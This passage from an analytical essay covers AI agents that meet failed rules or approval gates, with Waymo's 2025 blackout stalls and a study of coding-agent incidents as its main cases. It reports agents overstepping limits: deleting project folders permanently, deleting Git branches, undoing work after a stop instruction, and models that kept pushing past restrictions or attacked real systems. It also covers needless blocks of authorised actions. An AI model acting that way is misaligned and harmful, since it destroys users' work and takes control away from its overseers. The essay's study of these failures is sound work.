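Participants in the flour study said what they would do as the shopper, not what they would want as the friend who set the limit. The friend is the principal and has the better claim to decide. Shoppers and friends might give similar answers about flour, but a member of the public could be more easily persuaded by a loan applicant's excellent prospects than the bank that wrote the credit rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely than their participants did. For the closed-reviewer case, asking managers whether they would want the code released would be more useful than asking engineers whether they would release it.

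Matching people's refusal rates is also a strange goal for a single agent. Since 60% of people would deliver the pizza to an address 10.01 miles away, an agent that always delivered would differ from their rate by 40 percentage points. An agent that delivered at random 60% of the time would match it, but two customers at the same address could get different answers. A company would presumably prefer the consistent agent, even though it matches people less closely.

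People also break rules for poor reasons. Drivers speed because they are late, and few passengers would want a driverless car to copy them. In the 2022 water game, acceptance of leaving a needed queue rose from 28% when one character left to 57% when three or four did, and 72% when all eight did. The 72% figure is understandable, because no queue remains once everyone has left. The 57% figure suggests that people partly excuse a breach because others are committing it.

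Correct exceptions can similarly lead language models to break a rule later. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) compared runs with and without an earlier, correct exception. With the exception, one small Nemotron model's violations rose from 13 to 98 out of 192 runs, and GLM-4.7-Flash's rose from 43 to 63. An agent that has properly released one change after a reviewer left may therefore need to be reminded of the rule before it handles the next change.

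Experienced officials aren't a perfect example to copy either. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and Das (2026) found that caseworkers' overrides of recommended decisions peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Deserving cases may be more common then, but a model trained on those decisions could learn to consider the date as well as the merits of the case. Pokharel and Das treat overrides as limited, so a caseworker has to decide whether to use one now or save it for a stronger case. An AI agent has no such limit unless its principal sets one. A company could allow its agent two overrides a month and send any further cases to a manager, which would also limit the damage if the agent had learned to make exceptions for bad reasons.

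The number of copies of a model also changes the problem. When a person in a queue asks what would happen if everyone left it, the question is usually hypothetical. For the developer of a popular model, it is closer to a forecast, because many copies will probably decide alike. If a million shopping agents each overspend by a cent, their users lose $10,000 in total, which is surely better than a million missing cakes. But if every copy of a bank's agent approves applicants one point below the minimum credit score of 580, the real minimum becomes 579, and an applicant with 578 can make the same argument.

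A thousand human loan officers would make more varied mistakes than copies of one model, and the bank might find those mistakes harder to notice and correct. It can test a model on all the borderline scores before deployment and fix every copy at once, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared how five models read 56 rules. Most leaned towards broad readings, but this varied by model and rule. Changing models could therefore change how a company's rules apply, even if their wording stayed the same.

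An average verdict also hides differences between principals. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studied which purchases an agent may make automatically, and found that the right limit differs from person to person. When the researchers gave each model a written policy based on one user's choices, GPT-5.5's score for over-commitment, or going beyond what the user would allow, fell from 0.51 to 0.17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.42 to 0.11. They tested each policy on the same choices they had fitted it to, so the result shows that models can largely follow such a policy, but not that a policy learned from past choices will suit new ones. Often the principal can supply the policy directly. For example, a friend who cares more about the cake than the budget could ask the agent to spend "about $10".

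## Driverless cars at dark signals and coding agents held at faulty gates

A clear policy can still fail when hundreds of agents need help with it at the same time. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers. But a car could also request a person's confirmation that it should go, and it then had to wait for the answer. So many cars sent requests that evening that answers came late, and some cars stood still in traffic.

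### The evening of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune. The times below come from the utility's account in Smart Cities Dive and from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license its taxis.

| Time | What happened |
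|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's major outage begins |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation climb far above their usual level |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and starts parking or recalling the rest of the fleet |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

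Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo reported three days later, in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At some of these, a car requested a confirmation check from a remote assistant. The assistant sends advice without taking control, and the car then typically drives on, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo told the commission that assistants usually answer promptly.

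Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car apparently couldn't proceed without outside help. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, and the several accounts that reported more than 1,500 stalled cars were wrong. Waymo says some of the stops happened away from dark signals, because of traffic jams or erratic drivers. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, at most about 23% of the crossings would have involved a stop that long. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the remaining 60 or so.

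A few badly placed cars caused most of the known harm. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble started. Waymo says its cars coped well for the first few hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's filing doesn't include the hourly counts of requests that would settle this, or any explanation of why requests surged two hours after the outage peaked. Nightfall and Saturday-evening demand may both have contributed.

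### Why the queue outgrew the people answering it

The following figures are illustrative, not Waymo's. Assistants clear 40 requests a minute, and during the blackout 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after 30 minutes 600 requests are waiting. At 40 a minute, the newest will wait 15 minutes. More generally, a request that arrives $t$ minutes into the surge waits

$$\frac{(60-40)\,t}{40}=\frac{t}{2}\ \text{minutes}.$$

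Only four minutes into the surge, the wait reaches two minutes, long enough to count as a stop in Waymo's data, even though nobody has slowed down or made a mistake. If requests fall to 20 a minute after the first half hour, the assistants still need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

A real backlog would level off sooner, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. With 829 cars in the area, 600 waiting requests would mean most of them had stopped. But stopped cars also add to congestion, which can create new situations that need an assistant.

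The same team would have ample capacity on an ordinary day. If 800 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, the team receives eight requests per minute and can handle 40. That capacity is enough as long as the cars run into trouble independently. In a blackout, they all meet dark signals together, and if each car asks for help once every 13 minutes, the team receives about 60 requests per minute. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo has 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars.

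The power cut disabled the signals and caused a surge of requests that swamped the people the cars relied on for help. Waymo also runs a telephone line for police and fire crews, and it blamed the same surge for slow answers on that line. City staff called the line 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road.

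A company's approval system could fail in the same way. If its login service breaks and every reviewer's account appears closed, 300 agents may all follow the rule "ask the head of engineering", who would need 15 hours to answer them at three minutes each. The rule works well when one reviewer resigns, but in a mass failure the system should group the requests by cause and send one message: "300 changes are waiting because no reviewer can log in." The head can then have someone repair the login service, which is the only decision most of the requests need.

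### Where the cars stopped

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless car safety, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the failure "entirely foreseeable" and worried about what would happen in an earthquake.

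His criticism of the timing seems fair. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after requests surged, by which time the newest request in the illustrative queue would face a wait of more than 27 minutes. Waymo told the city hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. Suspending rides also doesn't immediately clear the streets, because a car may have to cross several dark junctions to reach its depot. Waymo had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

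In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post on a Stanford University site, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects to where the cars waited. German law requires a driverless car that can't legally continue to stop in the safest place it can reach. Smith has been pushing for the main industry definition of driving automation to include a minimum standard for such stops. That definition reserves "level 4" for cars that can deal with trouble without a human ready to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, which a human driver wouldn't do, arguably belongs at level 3.

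Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that the outage might have cut the cars' communications, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo later blamed the number of requests, which supports a version of the third explanation, but it didn't discuss how it ordered them. The order matters because some of the cars were blocking one another. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car stuck behind another Waymo that is still waiting, whereas answering the front car first would free both.

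Waymo's account doesn't mention a limit on how long a car waits for an answer. Waymo could add a timeout, after which the car would treat the junction as an all-way stop and go when it is clear. This would be lawful, since the only rule it sets aside is Waymo's own. But cars presumably request checks at the junctions where their software is least certain, so a timeout would send those cars forward without help. Pulling over to the kerb would be safer, as long as the car hasn't already entered the junction. A company that knows its assistants are behind on requests could also have cars look for a parking space before they reach the next dark signal.

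### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young, and that they worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can act sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and means they make fewer requests. At the city's hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also improved staffing for major incidents and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

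The regional mark is probably the most important of these changes. In the illustrative queue, cutting requests by just over a third would stop the backlog from growing, while doing the same by hiring would take 50% more staff. The mark also lets staff establish once that the power is off, instead of having assistants answer the same question at hundreds of junctions.

Some more illustrative numbers show why a car needs less help once it has this information. Say that one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and that the car's software always recognises a dark signal but also mistakes one lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one. A signal that looks dark is then about as likely to be lit as dark, and asking a person is sensible. If half the signals in the region are dark, the probability that the software is right rises to

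$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.001}\approx 0.999.$$

A car's reading that a signal is dark, which needs confirmation on an ordinary day, hardly needs it in a blackout, provided somebody has marked the blackout region correctly. If the marked region includes streets that still have power, a car there may be too ready to treat a lit signal as dark while crossing traffic has a green light.

The mark also doesn't show whether the junction is clear or who is directing traffic. During the outage, police officers directed traffic at some junctions. A car that crosses dark signals more decisively has to notice an officer as well as other vehicles. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its taxis partly because of how they handled manually controlled junctions.

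### Regulators and later emergencies

The state commission questioned Waymo about the outage in January 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative told the commission's conference on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo initially refused to say how many times its cars had stopped, claiming the figure was a trade secret, but voluntarily disclosed it three weeks later. It also argued that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules should address.

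San Francisco's supervisors held their own hearing on 2 March, but the city has little power over driverless taxis. Waymo's representatives apologised and accepted responsibility for poor communication with the city. They wouldn't say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have enough staff to answer more quickly. They also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software.

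A 2024 state law required driverless-car companies to run, by 1 July 2026, a telephone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The line should help a dispatcher whose ambulance is blocked, but the law doesn't limit how long a car may sit in a junction waiting for a remote assistant, which could block the ambulance to begin with. Rules on remote assistance itself would go further, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles was drafting standards for remote drivers soon after the outage. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also wanted companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets passed a certain size.

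No later power cut on a similar scale appears to have tested Waymo's fix, though San Francisco has had other disruptions. Over the Fourth of July weekend, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused jams, and the company paused service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These incidents suggest that Waymo's cars still become obstacles when conditions change across a whole city, but they don't show how the cars would now behave at dark signals.

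Waymo's cars have also made the opposite error. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California had banned them from its freeways starting 11 November 2026. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the November recall, a software update, also covered closed freeway lanes.

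Waymo's cars waited at dark signals for permission that the law didn't require, and on freeways they drove past restrictions that were working. There is no evidence that the fix for the dark signals caused the freeway problem, and failing to recognise a closure is different from deciding to ignore one. But the two cases show why Waymo should test cars meant to "navigate more decisively" at road closures as well as at dark signals. A regulator that counted only stalled cars would reward a company for making its cars proceed too readily.

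### Authorised actions that a gate blocked

Waymo's cars usually got an answer eventually, but some coding agents have met gates that would never open. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied public bug reports about the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google), and reconstructed 30 episodes in which the agent, or the software around it, departed from what the user expected. In three of them, the agent or that software blocked an action the user had clearly authorised and left no way forward.

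Users of the Codex desktop app had given the agent full access to their files and set approvals to "never" so that it wouldn't keep interrupting them. They then authorised it to delete particular cache folders and files, which they had checked beforehand. The app rejected the deletions before the commands started and displayed only "blocked by policy", without naming the policy. The users couldn't approve the deletions because the "never" setting had removed the approval prompt. One user took the app's code apart and found that a saved setting, hidden from the screen, was overriding the visible one.

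Waiting was useless, and so was asking for permission the user had already given. The agent could best have helped by stopping, reporting the exact error message, and explaining that something other than the visible setting seemed to be blocking the deletion. It shouldn't have looked for another command to empty the folder, because the user's permission to delete didn't extend to getting round the app's policy, which on a work computer might belong to the employer.

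In the other case, a user had explicitly agreed to a delegated review, but the agreement reached the system through another task's output rather than directly from the user, and the system rejected it. If that output contained text from a web page or an outside contributor, an attacker could have faked the user's agreement in the same way, so the refusal was a reasonable default. The problem was that the system kept its record of the denial only in memory, and the user couldn't recover it afterwards. Asking the user to confirm directly would have kept the protection and let the review go ahead.

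Yan separately discusses a user who got stuck in a loop, pressing "Continue" after reading a safety block. The logs show 15 identical terminations, and the last eight runs each ended within four to eight seconds without doing anything. The button made it seem that trying again might work, as did the network error that led coding agents to retry blocked addresses in the experiments described earlier.

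Yan recommends that when software blocks an authorised action, it should give a stable reason and let the user approve only that action on the spot. The narrow scope matters because a user who can only choose between a permanent block and full access will probably choose full access.

### Boundaries that did not hold

In other episodes, agents did things that their users had tried to prevent. A Gemini CLI user wrote rules against deleting Git branches, which are separate lines of work on a project. The program listed 14 such rules as active, and the agent deleted a branch twice anyway, because the program loaded the rules but didn't apply them to shell commands. Another Gemini CLI user asked, in effect, to see a list of old notes before the agent deleted any. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. (The request had no punctuation, and a commenter pointed out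 that it was possible to misread it.)

One Claude Code episode is closer to an agent getting past an obstacle. The agent tried to move some folders but failed because the destination wasn't empty. It then permanently deleted the originals, and the user lost five project directories. Earlier in the session, it had moved files to the trash, where the user could recover them. The failed move was a reason to stop and report the problem, or at least to use the trash again.

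An agent can do damage even when it obeys an instruction to stop. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" because the agent had started making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command to undo its changes, without checking whether the user had unsaved work. An instruction to stop should therefore also specify whether the agent may undo what it has done.

Yan attributes many episodes of both kinds to users being unable to see which control was in charge. In 17 of the 30 episodes, a control worked as built, but users couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. Only three involved the failure of a control that users had understood correctly. In one of the 17, a user's safety rules loaded only if the agent opened files with one tool. The agent used shell commands instead, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file ended up in the backups.

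These episodes are therefore little evidence of agents' judgment. An agent can't decide whether to override a rule that never loaded. The branch deletions happened because the program failed to enforce the rules, regardless of how the agent interpreted them. A company reviewing such an incident should first check what the agent had received, since retraining the agent won't repair a rule loader.

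Earlier models would stop when they met a restriction, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later model that often kept trying. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, mentioned earlier, examined models that acted against real systems because they had been falsely told they were in a simulation. A company that has relied on its agents stopping at a faulty gate should check that they still do whenever it changes models.

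### Why thirty episodes give no rates

Yan chose the 30 episodes because they had enough public detail to reconstruct, and warns against reading the counts, including the three needless blocks, as rates. A search of the three products' bug trackers returned 1,161 candidates, and a script marked 608 of them as promising. An earlier round had picked 16 reports for reasons nobody recorded. Yan then read the 90 highest-ranked reports that hadn't already been coded. Yan was still finding new technical problems in each batch of 30 reports, so the list of failure types is probably incomplete.

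The 30 episodes aren't independent either, because they come from only 24 underlying technical problems. One researcher coded all the episodes and didn't carry out a planned check of the coding's consistency. These limits rule out comparing the three products, but they are reasonable for a study of how failures happen, and Yan is open about them.

The selection also favours dramatic failures. To qualify, a report had to describe a consequential action or change in the agent's control state, and either an apparent crossing of the user's boundary or a failed attempt to intervene or recover. A user who deletes a cache folder by hand after the agent fails to do it will rarely write a bug report, and the report might not qualify anyway. Suppose users report one in 50 harmful deletions but only one in 5,000 needless blocks. If a tracker had nine deletion reports for every block report, there would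 be about 5,000 needless blocks for every 450 harmful deletions, making the blocks about 11 times as common.

Bug trackers also don't record how many times agents met a gate without trouble, so they can't provide the denominator for a rate. A company can get one from its own logs. If its gates blocked 10,000 actions last month, it can draw 200 at random and ask the people responsible whether they had authorised each one. If they had authorised six, about 3% of the blocks were needless, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 6%. It should draw a second sample from the actions the gates let through, because the first can't reveal wrong overrides.

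## What developers tell their agents to do when they are blocked

A company can repair its own gates, but how an agent behaves at a faulty one also depends on the developer that trained the model. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and a new version was released on 29 October 2026. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. A blocked agent needs to know whether it may conclude that a rule has lapsed, whom it must ask, what it may do while it waits, and whether it must fail the task if no answer comes.

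Both documents set out aims that real models may not meet. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its models didn't yet fully follow the Spec. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version contains the same admission. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for measuring how far models fall short of the Spec.

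### May the agent decide that a rule has lapsed?

Under the October 2025 Spec, an agent may set an instruction aside if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, if a later message of the same rank supersedes it, if it looks like a mistake, or if the agent is unable to carry it out. A later message can supersede an earlier one just by changing the context so that the earlier one no longer matters. If the agent is unsure whether the context has changed, it should lean towards assuming it hasn't.

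In the closed-reviewer case, nobody has sent a later message. The agent learned from the staff directory that the reviewer had left, and under the Spec, tool output is information with no authority of its own. The agent might reasonably suspect a mistake, since the company can't have meant to rely on someone who was about to leave, but it should then ask before doing anything with serious consequences. It should therefore report the closed account and hold the code.

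The provision for instructions that an agent can't carry out is easier to misread. It says the agent should be open about the problem and then try to follow the remaining instructions. Suppose the company had written its rule as two steps, "1. Get the reviewer's approval" and "2. Release the change." An agent that reported step 1 as impossible and went on to step 2 would be following the provision literally, and it would release unreviewed code. The Spec also requires the agent to consider the purpose of its instructions, which should prevent this, but "Never release until the reviewer approves" is safer wording because the agent can't treat approval and release as separate steps.

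OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 version, calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. The new text gives an agent less room to decide that a rule has lapsed than the announcement might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows a model to consider how a user would respond to overlooked consequences, but not to treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made. KIberblick adds that preferences a model infers from context never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. An agent that predicts, perhaps correctly, that the company would waive review for a tidier settings page could therefore include that prediction in its report but couldn't act on it.

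In one of the new examples, an agent that pays bills automatically asks the user before paying if the payee's bank details have changed. The agent treats the change as a reason to do less than its instructions allow, but a blocked agent is more likely to treat a change as a reason to do more. If the bill-paying agent is wrong, the user has to answer an unnecessary question, whereas an agent that wrongly releases code could cause an outage. It therefore makes sense to let agents infer much more freely that they should do less than that they may do more.

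Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bill example has that weakness, because changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. An example where the agent asks and nobody replies would be more useful.

### What changed between October 2025 and October 2026

The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most to a blocked agent.

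| Subject | October 2025 | Added or changed by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Stay strictly within an agreed scope, and seek approval to go beyond it | Don't get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly; don't treat a predicted decision as a real one |
| Side effects | Minimise them, as a root-level rule that nobody can override | The rule is now user-level, so a user can explicitly override it |
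| Clarifying questions | Weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking | Ask or state the assumption if a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly; check if the user might not endorse the request on reflection |

Some of these changes may not date from October, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision on 18 August 2026. Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

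The 2025 version already required an agent to keep its sub-agents within its own scope. The new note on indirect action goes further. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to release code also shouldn't edit a schedule so that the deployment server releases it overnight.

Mowshowitz regrets the change on side effects, but the change makes little difference in the closed-reviewer case. The approval rule comes from the company and ranks above the engineer's instructions, so the engineer can't waive it by telling the agent not to worry about side effects. The 2025 version also already let users agree with the agent on which side effects were acceptable. One part of the old rule is still root-level. A model must treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. The models described earlier that attacked real systems during tests had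 been told they were in a simulation, so this rule might not have stopped them.

### Why ranking instructions doesn't help when nobody answers

The Spec ranks instructions by source, an order OpenAI calls the chain of command. Root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of the company that built the application, and the user's instructions. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version leaves this order fundamentally unchanged.

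Ranking instructions by who gave them settles many conflicts. If an engineer asks the agent for a release by Friday but the company's setup forbids unapproved releases, the agent follows the company's rule and misses the deadline.

If the company issued both instructions, they have the same rank, and a later instruction displaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Read literally, a deadline set in March could then displace an approval rule set in January. That would usually be the wrong result, because whoever set the deadline presumably expected the reviewer to approve the change in time. The agent should ask which instruction gives way. (For two conflicting root-level rules, the 2025 version has a simpler answer, which is to do nothing.)

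Without the deadline, the approval rule is the only instruction that applies, so there is nothing to rank it against. The agent is already obeying the rule and could go on obeying it forever without getting a reply, whatever priority the rule has.

The ranking does help determine whose reply would count, but a valid reply can still fail to qualify. If the head of engineering emails "Use the deputy instead" and the agent reads the message through an email tool, the message has no authority by default because it is a tool's output. As with the delegated review that Codex rejected, this protects against forgery but could leave an agent unable to act on the right answer. The company should state in the agent's setup where valid decisions will appear, such as in the approval system's records.

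Urgency doesn't raise an instruction's rank either. Under the 2025 version, a model shouldn't reinterpret a higher-ranking rule because a lower-ranking message argues, for example, that thousands of people will otherwise die. This protects the approval rule from invented emergencies, but it also keeps real ones from loosening the rule, so the company has to provide for those separately.

### Whom the agent must ask

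Under the 2025 version, an agent that can't finish its task within the agreed scope should notify the user and seek approval. Only "the original user or developer" can widen the scope. Read literally, this leaves nobody who can approve a change if both the engineer who set up the agent and the reviewer have left. A company can avoid this problem by assigning approval to a role, such as "whoever is on call".

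Contacting other people isn't automatically allowed. OpenAI lists sending emails among an agent's side effects. In its example, a user is having trouble with a colleague, and the assistant can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, an agent with no permission to contact staff should tell the engineer who assigned the task that the reviewer has left, and let the engineer approach the head of engineering. This works on a weekday afternoon but could add many hours on a Saturday night, so the scope should list the people the agent may contact directly.

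The request should also be easy to answer. The 2025 version requires the agent to explain what information it will send, and to whom, before it takes a sensitive action. A blocked agent could similarly explain that the reviewer's account has closed and propose replacements, just as a stopped driverless car in Germany must propose manoeuvres to its supervisor.

### Letting other work continue

The 2025 version advises agents to ask clarifying questions and, where feasible, continue preliminary work at the same time. Approval systems can allow this by returning control to the agent while a release is pending. The system should save the exact version of the change when the agent requests the release, and proceed with it only if nobody has altered the change since.

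The main question is what to do about work that builds on the pending change. Suppose the agent has ten hours of other work, four of which depend on the change, and the reviewer sends back one change in five in a way that ruins the dependent work. If the agent does all ten hours, it wastes

$$4\times 0.2=0.8\ \text{hours}$$

on average. If it leaves the dependent work alone, those four hours remain undone when the approval arrives. Carrying on is usually better, as long as the agent keeps the dependent work separate so that it can discard it easily.

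This design helps most when reviewers are slow. If a reviewer has left, it may hide the problem, because the agent still looks productive while changes pile up awaiting release. After two weeks the company might have 30 finished changes and no releases, and whoever takes over the reviews would face the whole backlog at once. The system should therefore show how long each request has been pending and alert someone when one has waited too long.

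### Set responses to a denied request

A company can also decide in advance how its agent should respond to each possible result of a request, so that the agent has a permitted next step and less reason to improvise. For releases, the instructions might look like this.

| Result of the request | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The reviewer rejects the change and gives reasons | Revise the change and ask again |
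| The reviewer rejects it without reasons | Ask once for the reasons, and leave the change unreleased |
| Nobody answers within two working days | Ask the deputy |
| The reviewer's account is closed | Ask the head of engineering to name a new reviewer |
| Nobody answers before the task's time limit | Stop, and report the release as not done |

The company wants an agent to ask the approver's deputy when a request has gone unanswered for two days, but an agent that asks the deputy after a denial is looking for a more lenient reviewer. If the system returns the same "not approved" message in both cases, the agent can't tell them apart and so can't choose correctly.

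Telling a blocked agent to "skip" is useful but dangerous, because the agent may skip a required approval instead of the action that needs it. If an agent has to update ten documents and one is locked, it can skip that one, finish the other nine, and report the one it left out. But if it has to release a change and the approval step doesn't work, skipping that step overrides the approval requirement. The instruction should therefore be to skip the action that needs approval and everything that depends on that action.

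### Must the agent fail the task?

Every scope under the 2025 version must include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope. In OpenAI's example of a business trip, the assistant proposes to finish all its bookings within 24 hours. For the agent waiting for the departed reviewer, the timer ends the wait without giving the agent permission to proceed, and leaves an unfinished task that someone may notice.

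Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and it requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft isn't evidence of how its current models behave.

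Under the draft, the agent whose reviewer has left couldn't use the departure as grounds for releasing the code. It would leave the code unreleased and accept that it had failed. Getting approval from an automated account that accepts everything should count as a workaround. Asking the head of engineering for a new reviewer shouldn't, because the head of engineering has authority over the rule.

The duty to fail still leaves open how long to wait first. An agent that failed after ten minutes of silence would be useless at a company where reviewers take lunch. But the time limit can be much shorter than it would be if the agent planned to override. In the earlier example of a reviewer whose answers take an hour on average but occasionally days, the chance of still having no answer after $t$ hours was $1/(1+t)^2$. Stopping after 24 hours would cut off only

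$$\frac{1}{25^2}=0.16\%$$

of the requests that such a reviewer would have answered. The threshold for an override in that example was 98 hours. Stopping early does little harm if the agent saves its work, since a late approval can restart the task.

### Strict stopping or inferred intent

The best argument for strict stopping is that it gets the rule repaired. Suppose 40 changes a month need approval from the reviewer who left. If agents guess what the company would want and are right 95% of the time, they will make two wrong releases a month, and the rule may stay broken because work continues. If the first agent stops and reports the problem, the company loses perhaps a day and fixes the rule for the other 39 changes. Agents that go ahead could also report the problem, but in the earlier experiments, none of the agents that got past outdated instruction files repaired them.

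Strict stopping is also easier to check. A reviewer can see from the logs whether an agent stopped, but has to ask the principal whether the agent correctly inferred their wishes, which the agent could have asked itself. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends the chain of command on related grounds, arguing that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

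The argument for having agents infer intent is that instructions fail most often in situations their writers didn't foresee, where an agent that only follows the wording is least useful. In the case of the closed reviewer account, such an agent might message the account every morning until the agent's timer runs out. An agent that understands why the company wanted a second reader would look for another qualified engineer, summarize the change, and ask for that engineer to take over the review. Neither agent releases the code, but the second could get it approved the same day.

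The urgent security fix is a harder test. Suppose the agent's scope covers editing code and requesting reviews, but not switching off pages. The 2025 version allows no exception for an action outside the scope, even one that seems to be in the user's interest. On the earlier figures, letting the theft continue until somebody woke up would cost the company four times as much as switching off the page. The October 2026 version doesn't clearly allow an exception either, because the agent would only be predicting that the company would want the page off. A human agent who couldn't reach anyone might rely on agency of necessity.

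Inferring the company's intent would help if the agent's scope were vague. An agent with access to the page controls and an instruction to "keep the customer site secure" could reasonably conclude that switching off a leaking page was part of its job, because it would be interpreting a permission the company had given. The same instruction wouldn't let the agent deploy its fix, because the company had explicitly forbidden unreviewed releases.
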